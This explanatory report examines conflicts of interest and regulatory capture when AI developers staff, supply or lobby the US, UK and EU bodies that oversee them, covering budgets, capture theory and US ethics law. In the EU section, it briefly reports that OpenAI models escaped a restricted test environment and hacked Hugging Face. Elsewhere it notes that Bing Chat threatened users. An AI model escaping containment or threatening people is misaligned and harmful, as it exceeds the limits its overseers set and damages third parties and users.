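# Conflicts of interest when AI developers gain access to the agencies that oversee them

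## Who oversees AI developers, and how developers come to work inside government

An AI developer is a company that builds advanced general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the best known. Several governments now run bodies that test these models, set or enforce rules for them, or advise the people who do. In this report, "overseer" means any of these bodies.

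The agencies that oversee AI companies also depend on them. They hire staff from the companies, test models the companies lend them, and work in governments that use the companies' products. Each of these ties gives a company, or someone with a financial stake in it, a chance to influence official judgments about that company. Governments have long had the same problem with banks, drug makers and defence contractors, and they manage it with rules on conflicts of interest. Those rules are hard to apply to AI because so few people outside the companies have the skills to oversee them.

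### The overseers in Washington, London and Brussels

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small office in the Commerce Department, oversees AI developers in the United States. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in 2026. Its staff test American developers' models under voluntary agreements, test foreign models and, in theory, coordinate other federal agencies on AI risks. No statute assigns CAISSI these tasks. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed its findings.

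The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, does have enforcement power. In 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company's Mythos and Fable models went offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes this as, in effect, the start of a licensing regime. CAISSI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but the evaluation had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer.

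Reports of CAISSI's budget differ, mostly because they count different funds. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British counterpart's budget. Transformer gives about $15 million and puts British funding at almost six times that. The lower figure is the "up to" $10 million that Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026. The higher one adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the centre receives over two years. The reports roughly agree about Britain, implying budgets of about $80 million and just under $90 million. The lower American figure is probably the better guide to what the centre can count on, since the loan runs out.

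The centre may get more money. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that level "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew it. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress must still vote separately to provide the funds.

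Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and dates from November 2023. It has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI. In its annual accounts, DSIT (2026) reports that the institute has over 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 models, and has access agreements with the major developers. In October 2026, the government promised the institute another £120 million.

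Those access agreements are not backed by law. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. Goodwill was not enough in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The interruption came from US government pressure rather than a dispute between AISI and the companies, and Britain had no legal means of resisting it.

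The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of these three overseers that can compel developers to act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

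The Office is short of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times count of about 40 in the AI safety unit two months later, probably the same group, and adds that budget limits have also slowed enforcement. There is also a gap in the Act, which generally exempts testing that takes place before a model's release. When OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it was unclear whether the Office could act because of this exemption.

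### Why the overseers need the companies

People mostly learn how frontier models behave by building them or working closely with people who do, and few institutions besides the large companies can afford the computing power to build them. Obernolte gave this as a reason for a separate bill on shared computing for academics, saying that as costs rise, advanced research might go on only "behind closed doors" at large companies. A public body that wants this expertise now has to recruit from the places that already have it. AISI did so, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and Google.

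Government is at a disadvantage on pay when it recruits. AISI, for example, pays less than the private sector, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting top technical people anyway. The pay gap matters for conflicts of interest because a lower salary is easiest to accept for people who already own valuable shares in a former employer or who expect to return to industry in a few years.

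In the United States and Britain, testers also depend on developers to lend them models. Testers know that if they publish a harsh finding, the developer can decline to lend the next model, and the developer doesn't have to say so. The main advantage of the European arrangement is that legal powers reduce this dependence.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that providers' own criteria and internal know-how still partly determine what compliance, safety and even "frontier" mean in practice. An official who can demand every document a company holds may still need the company's help to judge whether a test was a good one. Sometimes industry also supplies the test. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluation services for AI models, published a set of test questions on chemical risk that government agencies are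 meant to use in judging models. Scale produced the questions through a partnership with CAISSI, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that they are the first benchmark from that partnership.

### People, models and data

Companies come to work inside government by three routes. The most familiar is the revolving door, in which company staff take government jobs and officials leave to join companies. Paul Christiano, who led work at OpenAI on alignment (getting models to do what their makers intend), is now head of AI safety at CAISI. Such an appointment gives the overseer knowledge it could hardly get otherwise. Some appointees may also have shares or friends in the industry, share its habits of thought, or hope for a later job there.

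A newer route into government is through models, which the government buys or accepts as a gift and officials then use for public work. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits (prepaid use of AI models) from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same announcement included an extra £120 million for AISI, which tests both companies' models. The credits may well be good for public health, but they also give the government something to lose if it falls out with either supplier.

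The third route is access to data that the government holds. One of the bills that the House committee approved in June 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent agency, write guidelines to make federal data more accessible for training AI models. That is a mild example, since the guidelines would be voluntary and much government data is harmless. But overseers also hold more sensitive information. A body that tests several developers' models learns things about each developer that would be valuable to the others.

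Lobbying works differently because it comes from outside government. When OpenAI urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, any official who heard the request knew which company was making it and could discount it. (Here the company wanted a stronger overseer, so lobbying need not aim to weaken oversight.) It is much harder to discount advice from a colleague who holds shares in the company, or from software the company built. Lobbying laws usually require lobbyists to register and disclose meetings, but they do little to address what a tester owns or whose model drafted a memo.

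### Conflict of interest, corruption and capture

A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could improperly influence an official's judgment, whether or not it does.

Suppose an honest engineer leaves an AI developer for a government testing team and keeps her shares in the company. The team asks her to test whether the company's latest model will help someone make a biological weapon. Much of the work is left to her judgment, including how many ways she tries to trick the model, what counts as dangerous help, and when to stop testing. After two weeks she has found nothing serious and reports that the safeguards held. Finding a serious flaw might have delayed the release and reduced the value of her shares.

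Nobody can tell from her report whether her shares affected her testing. A tester with no stake might have stopped on the same day, or might have continued for another week and found the flaw. She may not know herself whether the shares influenced her, and she may even have pushed harder than a disinterested colleague would have because she was anxious to seem fair. The conflict exists in every case because she holds the shares while working on this assignment. Pointing it out therefore does not accuse her of misconduct. Her good character cannot remove the conflict, so a remedy has to change either what she owns or what she works on.

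Ethics rules commonly distinguish actual, potential and apparent conflicts. Her conflict is actual from the moment she takes the assignment, and moving her to test a rival's model would not remove it, since a bad result for the rival could raise the price of her own shares. If the team had employed her only to maintain its office network, the conflict would be potential, because her duties would not affect the value of her shares until someone moved her to testing. An apparent conflict is one that outsiders would reasonably suspect but that does not exist. If she had sold all her shares before she started and no public record showed it, a newspaper could fairly ask whether she still had a stake in the company whose model she was testing. Apparent conflicts still do damage, because a test result is of little use to the public if they don't believe it, but disclosure is often enough to resolve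 them.

It would be corruption if she agreed to pass the model in return for money or a promised job, and a prosecutor could try to prove that she had. A conflict of interest can exist without wrongdoing, and most conflicts probably never lead to any.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own actions, lastingly diverts its oversight from the public interest to the industry's interest. The term describes an institution, so one engineer who owns shares does not amount to capture. An agency could be captured even if none of its staff owned shares, for instance if years of industry pressure led it to run only the tests that companies found convenient. Conflicts of interest are one way capture can begin, though theories of capture disagree about how important they are.

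### Two opposite errors

The agency could take the engineer off the test, but whether it should depends on who would replace her. If three colleagues can do the work equally well, the agency loses almost nothing. If she is the only person on the team who knows how to get past that model's safeguards, removing her avoids a possible bias but guarantees a loss of skill, and the developer may face an easier test than she would have given it.

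A government can err by letting a company judge itself. This can happen openly, as in September 2026, when President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. The same thing can happen gradually inside an agency, if the company's former employees run the tests, the company's model drafts the findings and the agency uses the company's own criteria for a pass.

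A government can also err by shutting out people who understand the technology. In April 2026 the White House removed a former Anthropic researcher as head of the American centre after four days. Accounts attribute the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, so it was hardly an ethics measure, but a strict ban on hiring from developers would have excluded the same person.

There is some evidence that former company staff can be effective testers. AISI's team includes many OpenAI and Google alumni. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISSI. This counts against the idea that hiring from industry must produce lenient tests, but it is not conclusive. AISI has far more money and staff than CAISSI, which could explain the difference, and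 a list of the faults that testers found doesn't show what they missed or chose not to pursue.

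## How access turns into influence, and how to recognise it

Economists and lawyers have described several ways an industry's access to government becomes influence over government decisions. Some involve an official knowingly doing wrong, but others can happen even when the official is honest, and rules against bribes or share ownership don't prevent those.

### Regulation that an industry wants

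George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that industries usually seek out regulation and get rules that mainly benefit them. Many economists at the time assumed instead that governments regulate to protect the public. People now treat the article as the founding text on regulatory capture, although Stigler never used that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

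A government can tax and forbid, so it can do things for an industry that no company can do for itself. Stigler listed four favours that industries ask for: money, limits on new competitors, measures that hold back rival products or promote complementary ones, and help keeping prices up. Limits on competitors are often worth more than money, since a subsidy attracts new firms that claim part of it. In return, industries offer votes and resources such as campaign contributions. Voters seldom stop the exchange because each of them loses only a little from any one favour, and finding out about it would take more effort than it is worth. The industry, however, has enough at stake to campaign against a politician who refuses.

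Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States set higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railway journeys were long (so trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the trains. In a second test, on when states began to license 11 occupations, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and Stigler called the results "not robust".

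The theory has held up better than its boldest claim. A ProMarket appraisal fifty years later listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). In this version, even rules that make people safer can favour large firms, because they can more easily afford to comply. Peltzman's examples are the tests American law requires for new drugs and the 2010 banking rules, which drove many smaller banks out of business.

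Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, in which powerful organisations use the rules to enrich themselves unjustly. The argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often capture happens. Dickinson shares the worry in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) and concludes that governments should mostly rely on general law, such as liability for harm and fraud, because the largest technology companies would shape any statute written for AI.

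Other experts worry more about rules that are too weak. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), and in most sessions the fear was that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three interviewees discussed companies using rules to hurt competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant in an industry where training a model could cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer described an intermediate case, in which a large company may ask the government to make its existing practices compulsory. This costs the company little but forces its rivals to spend money. A company's support for a rule, or opposition to it, is therefore weak evidence about whom the rule serves.

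### An official who can hide a finding

Stigler wrote mainly about politicians and parties, and his theory explains little about a tester in a government laboratory. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, offers a model that fits the tester better. In it, a legislature sets the terms of regulation, an agency investigates, and a firm knows more about itself than either of them does. In the original, the firm's secret is its costs. A firm with low costs would like the legislature to believe they are high, because it can then keep more money. The agency sometimes finds proof of the true costs and sometimes finds nothing. It can't forge proof, but it can hide what it has found, and the legislature can't tell a hidden finding from an unsuccessful search.

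The firm will therefore pay for silence, up to what silence is worth to it. Much of that value gets lost on the way to the official. A bribe is risky, and a promise of a job may cost the firm more than it is worth to the person who gets it. Concealment becomes tempting when

company's gain × share of the gain that can reach the official > official's reward for honesty

Suppose a government tester finds that a new model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon. If she reports it, the developer must delay the release, at a cost of $50 million. Suppose also that 2% of this sum can reach her, perhaps as a well-paid job two years later, and that an honest report is worth $20,000 to her in bonuses and better prospects of promotion. Her temptation is $50 million × 2%, or $1 million, which is fifty times her reward for honesty. The share would have to fall below 0.04% before honesty paid better.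 (These figures are only illustrative, and many officials would refuse the million.)

Shares in the company usually give an official a much smaller fraction of the gain. An official who holds $1 million of stock in a company worth $500 billion owns two millionths of it, so her part of a $50 million gain is $100. Her stock matters when a finding could move the share price. If bad news would cut the price by 5%, she stands to lose $50,000, which is more than her reward for reporting it. Unlike a job offer, the stock gives her this incentive without a bargain with anyone.

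Each safeguard works on a particular term of the condition.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Effect in the example, used alone |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on later jobs with the company, or a duty to sell its shares | The share that can reach the official | If the share falls from 2% to 0.1%, the temptation falls from $1 million to $50,000 |
| Taking the official off the test | The share, by giving the work to someone without a tie | The share falls to about zero, but the replacement may be less likely to find the flaw |
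| A second, independent test | The company's gain from one official's silence | If the second team would find the flaw four times in five, the expected gain falls to $10 million and the temptation to $200,000 |
| Bonuses or promotion for serious findings | The reward for honesty | The reward would have to exceed $1 million |
| Checks on past tests, with penalties | The reward for honesty, since concealment now carries a risk | A 10% chance of losing $500,000 adds $50,000 to the reward |

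Taking her off the test is the only one of these measures that is enough alone. A job ban and a second test together reduce the temptation to $10,000 (0.1% of $10 million), which is less than the existing reward. Rewards and penalties look weak because the company's gain is so large compared with a civil servant's pay. The gap may be wider in AI than in this example, since delaying a leading model could cost far more than $50 million.

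Laffont and Tirole also concluded that a legislature should reduce what the firm gains from influencing the agency by letting less depend on the agency's report, even if regulation then becomes less efficient. For AI, an overseer could respond to a finding in steps, such as restricting a few uses of a model first, so that the choice between full release and none doesn't depend on one report. The drawback is that a dangerous model might stay partly available in the meantime.

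The model leaves out what may be the most common case, in which a tester stops looking before finding anything to hide. The official in the model already has the proof and decides only whether to hide it, but a real tester also decides how hard to look. The engineer who kept her shares and ended her test after two weeks could pass any inquiry into concealment. Penalties for hiding findings wouldn't affect her, but selling the shares or having a second team repeat the work would.

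### Too much information, or too little

An overseer can also lose control of a decision even when nobody hides anything. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how this happens. American agencies must generally invite public comments on the rules they propose and consider what they receive, and a court may overturn a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. The law does little to limit how much anyone sends, so a rich company can submit thousands of pages of accurate technical material. The agency's staff spend their time on those pages, groups with less money can't keep up, and eventually the company is almost the only outsider still arguing about the details.

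A testing body could also receive more information than it can review. The EU AI Office can demand a developer's documents, but its small evaluation unit would struggle to read everything a large company could send in reply. Safeguards against private gain don't address this problem. The overseer needs more staff, or the right to demand a short answer and to penalise a misleading one.

There is little evidence so far of overload in AI policy. Only one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees raised it, pointing to the many industry comments on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten US agencies. It then used a language model to extract the sources cited in the 2,664 comments that were substantial.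 For comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research papers at about eight times the rate of businesses.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through information. The result does count against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with research citations. But it is a poor test of Wagner's argument, which is about volume. The study compared comments as if they were equally long, and it left out appended reports and extra attachments, where an overload would be easiest to see. It also couldn't measure any effect on regulators, since many of the requests had not led to a rule. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal and government sources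 at two to three times the businesses' rate, so industry's case may be better documented than the businesses' own comments suggest.

Withholding information seems to be the more common tactic in AI. It came up in nine of the 17 interviews, where examples included how little OpenAI published about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Casper and colleagues argue that withholding becomes more powerful when governments promise to wait for strong evidence before they regulate, because the companies hold much of that evidence. They object that one prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had ties to for-profit companies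 that the article didn't disclose, though they don't accuse everyone who asks for evidence of wanting delay.

### Shared outlook and status

James Kwak, a law professor who studied financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, described a kind of influence that requires neither payment nor secrecy, which he called "cultural capture". In a 2013 chapter, he argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, admire or know socially. Bank regulators who thought of themselves as financial professionals, admired successful bankers and met them often could come to believe sincerely that light regulation was correct.

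Status came up in seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews. One interviewee described politicians who wanted to be seen with "the cool tech CEO". Another said company executives dismissed outside experts as out of date and presented the people who build AI as the only ones who understand it. No interviewee thought regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak described for finance. But the interviews took place in January and February 2024, when few governments had AI testers. The testers governments have since hired from developers are much more likely to feel they belong to the same profession as the developers' staff.

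Influence is hard to recognise because it often comes with expertise. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing at which former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They were real experts, but what they said was partly useful and partly what suited the company. Overseers can learn from such people, but they need other sources to tell the two parts apart.

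Selling shares doesn't change anyone's friends or professional habits. Many of the interviewees thought targeted remedies for cultural capture were mostly impractical. Wei and colleagues collect modest suggestions, such as hiring people from varied backgrounds and teaching officials to notice the problem. A testing team could apply the first by having someone who has never worked for a developer review its choice of tests and pass threshold. That reviewer would probably need help with the technical details, but could still ask why the team had adopted a company's definition of acceptable risk.

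### A test for claiming capture

Because sincere agreement and capture can look the same from outside, the word "capture" is easy to misuse. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* in which Kwak's chapter appeared, set a demanding standard for it. Anyone who claims that an industry has captured a regulator should do the following:

- define the public interest in the matter, in a way that others can dispute
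- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

A company's approval of a rule isn't enough to meet this standard, because the rule may also be good for the public. A bad rule that the company never sought doesn't meet it either.

The much-cited case of Cédric O shows how hard the standard is to meet. O was France's minister for digital affairs and had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. After leaving office, he became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI developer Mistral, as Birhane, Angius and colleagues note in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). According to Wei and colleagues, he then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt Mistral from regulatory requirements. Two of their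 interviewees brought up the case independently.

The Act defines the public interest through its aim of a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. It also aims to promote the use of AI, so Mistral could argue that helping a European developer serves the Act's purpose. The intent and the action are clear too, but the shift in policy is missing. The final Act places binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office can now enforce them, though developers who release their models openly got lighter duties in some respects. Calling this capture would require showing that the lighter duties leave the public less protected than it would otherwise have been, and that Mistral's lobbying caused them. The French government may have wanted a strong national company anyway, although lobbyists also encouraged that wish. The present evidence shows an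 attempt to influence the law, but is not enough to establish capture.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, in which regulation still helps but less than it should. Dickinson's case for doing without new AI laws would be most persuasive if capture were usually strong. If it is usually weak, it makes more sense to repair the overseer than to abolish it.

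### What studies of AI policy have counted

No study has yet shown that an AI developer captured an overseer in this sense. Existing studies mostly describe how companies try to gain influence, and their numbers need careful reading.

Wei and colleagues chose their interviewees for their expertise and availability. The interviewees included two current or former congressional staffers, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, but nobody then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. They saw a table of possible mechanisms of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials discuss. One researcher complained that companies kept attention on the text and images their models produce and away from police and military uses. Interviewees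 named direct advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13 interviews and influence through academic research in 10.

The counts record what a small group of informed people worried about in early 2024, after the researchers had shown them a list, not how often each tactic worked. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy. They also named 14 goals that AI regulation should serve, so they would have had trouble agreeing on the first step of Carpenter and Moss's test. No government in the study was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose models, so the interviews provide little evidence about inspectors and testers, whose work matters most for conflicts of interest today.

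Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between 2023 and 2025. Outside the category of public argument and narrative, the most common type was evading the law, for instance by disregarding or misreading rules on privacy and copyright. Birhane and colleagues also found ten prominent cases of the revolving door, six of them in the United States. In four of the ten, an official still owned a stake in a company while in office.

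Birhane and colleagues' count of capture mechanisms measures accusations and attempts, not their effects. The mechanisms include exaggerating what a technology can do and complaining of unfair treatment, and a company can do both without changing any rules. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show a causal effect on regulation, although they also call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. At most, the count supports the part of Carpenter and Moss's test that concerns industry's actions.

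The numbers also depend heavily on who chose the articles and who read them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum but only 3% of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. Two people read each article separately. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common in 35. They then discussed their differences and settled on a final list. One reader had classed Mistral's partnership with a German defence company as economic coercion of the government, but the pair dropped the label because nobody had made a threat.

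News reports can also understate the problem. Journalists can report a minister's new job or a lobbyist's meeting, but they will rarely learn that a tester ended her work a week early.

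## Hiring people who hold a stake in an AI company

An agency will rarely find out afterwards whether a tester's shares influenced her work, so it needs to address them before she starts. It first lists what she and her family own or expect to receive, then works out which of her duties could change its value, and picks a remedy. She can sell the holding (divestment) or stay out of work that affects it (recusal), or the agency can give her written permission to act despite it (a waiver) or decline to hire her. The United States has detailed rules for each step, and several disputes in 2025 and 2026 tested them.

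### Listing the interests

Two criminal statutes matter most. Section 208 of Title 18, US Code, forbids executive branch employees to work on matters in which they have a financial interest. Section 209 forbids anyone other than the government to pay them for their government work. Breaking either law can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five if the breach was wilful.

Section 208 counts the official's own interests and those of her spouse, her minor children, her general partners in a business, any organisation she works for or helps to run, and any company with which she is negotiating a job. It leaves out adult children, which mattered in the case of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

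The list for someone who comes from an AI developer should therefore include shares, stock options, stakes in venture funds, a spouse's job in the industry and any right to return to the company. It should also include restricted stock units, which are shares that a company promises to give an employee in instalments as long as the employee stays.

Officials report their interests on disclosure forms, which the public can see for senior officials but not for most others. A 2026 review of the Commerce Department by the Office of Government Ethics, which supervises ethics rules across the executive branch, describes this process as a way to prevent, identify and resolve conflicts. But a form helps only if the reviewer understands the official's work. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General raised this problem about patent examiners, who judge companies' applications and so face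 conflicts similar to a model tester's. It recommended that the department involve the patent office's own experts in reviewing examiners' disclosures and train examiners on which holdings the rules exempt. The government's AI testing centre is also part of the Commerce Department, and the people who review its staff's disclosures would need similar help. For example, a lawyer may not know that a bad test result for one company's model could hurt a start-up that builds its product on that model.

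### Matters that name a company and matters that affect an industry

Section 208 applies only to what the law calls a particular matter, and only if the matter would directly and predictably affect the official's interest. A particular matter focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small, easily identified group. A test of one company's model qualifies. So does a rule for all developers of frontier models, because there are few of them. A change in business taxes doesn't, because it affects most of the economy.

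Officials may keep small holdings in publicly traded companies. The table gives the long-standing limits. The Office of Government Ethics can change these by regulation, so an agency should confirm the current limits before relying on them.

| Matter | Does section 208 apply? | Publicly traded holdings the official may keep | Does the one-year rule on former employers apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test of the company's own model, or a contract it is bidding for | Yes | Up to $15,000 | Yes |
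| A test of a rival's model that would affect the company's share price | Yes | Up to $25,000 | Usually not |
| A rule for all frontier AI developers | Yes | Up to $25,000 in one company and $50,000 in all affected companies | No |
| A change in general business taxes | No | Any amount | No |

These exemptions don't cover shares in a private company. An official with $500 of stock in a private AI developer can't use them, while a colleague with $14,000 of Microsoft stock can help judge Microsoft's bid for a contract. Holdings in diversified mutual funds are exempt at any size, so an official can sell her AI shares and buy a broad index fund, even though the fund will hold some AI stocks.

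A separate regulation keeps officials out of particular matters involving a former employer for one year, as Holman explains in *Conflicts of Interest Appear Rampant Within the Interior Department*. The Interior Department's inspector general found that Douglas Domenech, an assistant secretary there, had broken this rule. It applies even to officials who have sold all their shares, but only when the former employer is a party to the matter, and an agency can grant exceptions. An engineer who leaves an AI developer and sells her shares could immediately start writing rules for the whole industry, but normally couldn't test her old company's model for a year.

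The law is generally stricter about matters that name a company than about industry-wide rules, on the theory that a rule's effects are spread over many firms. That theory is weaker for frontier AI, where perhaps half a dozen companies would share the benefit of a lenient rule on testing before release. The rule could be worth far more to each of them than one good test result.

### Choosing a remedy

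Suppose an engineer joins a government agency for a year, on unpaid leave from a large, publicly traded AI company. She has $300,000 of restricted stock units, and $25,000 of them vest (become hers) every three months for three years. The agency asks her to help with a decision that would move the company's share price by 5%.

The decision is worth $300,000 × 5%, or $15,000, to her. The whole $300,000 counts because unvested units also rise and fall with the share price. The exemption for matters that name a company is also $15,000, but that limit applies to the value of the holding, and hers is twenty times the limit. In the earlier illustration of a tester who could hide a finding, an honest report was worth $20,000 to her, so this stock alone might not have changed her mind. She would still break the law by taking part, because Section 208 applies whether or not the $15,000 would tempt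 her.

Divestment is usually the best remedy for ordinary shares, because it ends the financial conflict and lets her do more of the job. The government can also let a regular employee postpone the capital gains tax on a sale that the ethics rules require. Unvested units are harder to deal with, because she doesn't own them yet and can't sell them. She could resign from the company and lose the $300,000. The company could instead give her all the shares early, but giving a large sum to someone about to join an agency that may oversee it raises a question under section 209. If she stays on leave from the company, giving up the stock isn't enough, because section 208 treats her employer's interests as her own.

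Recusal barely affects the work of an employee who holds a stake in an AI company if she is replacing a pensions database and the company has nothing to do with it. If she tests frontier models, she would have to stay out of tests of that company's models and probably of its rivals' too, so she couldn't do the job she was hired for. Senior officials who oversee a whole industry have the same problem. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that several officials in the Trump administration had nonetheless relied on recusal instead of selling holdings in industries they oversee.

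To grant a waiver, the official who appointed her must decide that her interest is "not so substantial" that it would probably affect the integrity of her work. The considerations include the dollar value, its share of her wealth and the importance of her role. For a young engineer, $300,000 may be most of what she owns, which would make her a poor candidate for a waiver. An investor worth $1 billion could hold $30 million in the same company, and it would be only 3% of his wealth. Considering the share of wealth makes some sense because people usually care less about a small change in a large fortune, but the same 5% price move would bring him $1.5 million.

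A testing agency should not hire the engineer if it needs her for the tests she must avoid, unless she gives up both her stock and the job she could return to. She might accept those terms for a permanent post, but few people would for a one-year post. A different government job would often be better.

### The US Tech Force and outside pay

The Trump administration ran into this problem when it created the US Tech Force, which brings technologists into federal agencies for one or two years. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, launched it in December 2025, aiming to recruit 1,000 people. By May 2026 the programme had made 180 to 200 hires, but only 10 had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Agencies must hire, clear and pay the recruits themselves, which is likely to cause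 delays, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reported that about 500 engineers had started by mid-November.

The programme is mainly for engineers early in their careers, but OPM also planned to recruit more than 100 managers from partner companies, which include OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. The managers could take leave and later return. Normally, people who resign from such companies lose their unvested stock. Scott Kupor directs OPM and was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, Kupor (2026) argues that nearly everyone the government would want from the private sector has deferred pay of this kind, and that making them forfeit it would be "unworkable". He also argues that, legally, stock earned in earlier years isn't payment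 for government work, even if it vests during that work.

The Justice Department's lawyers largely agreed on 3 March 2026. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026), they concluded that the units can generally go on vesting. A payment breaks section 209 only if there is an "intentional, direct link" between it and the government work, and the office uses six factors to look for one:

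1. whether the company has substantial dealings with the agency
2. whether the employee can influence the government on the company's behalf
3. whether the company says it is paying for government service
4. whether the circumstances point to another motive for the payment
5. whether the company makes the same payments to people who don't work for the government
6. whether it distributes the payments on a basis unrelated to government service.

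OPM supplied the facts, and the lawyers assumed they were true. The company in their example is large, diversified and publicly traded. Its contracts with the agency don't appear to be a large part of either side's budget. The company awarded the units in December 2024, before anyone discussed government service, and they vest as long as the employee remains with the company. The employee works at grade GS-14 on separate technology projects, makes no policy and stays out of every matter affecting the company.

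Recusal largely addresses the first two factors. If the employee can't act on the company's affairs, the amount of business the company does with the agency matters less. The lawyers gave little weight to the third factor because a company is unlikely to admit that it is paying for influence. They looked mainly at whether someone who took leave for another reason would also keep vesting. A company that allows leave only for personal events and government service would look more suspicious than one that also allows it for other jobs. Giving people in government better benefits than others on comparable leave, such as longer health insurance, could raise concerns under section 209. A discretionary stock award made around the time the company nominates someone for the Tech Force could also raise concerns.

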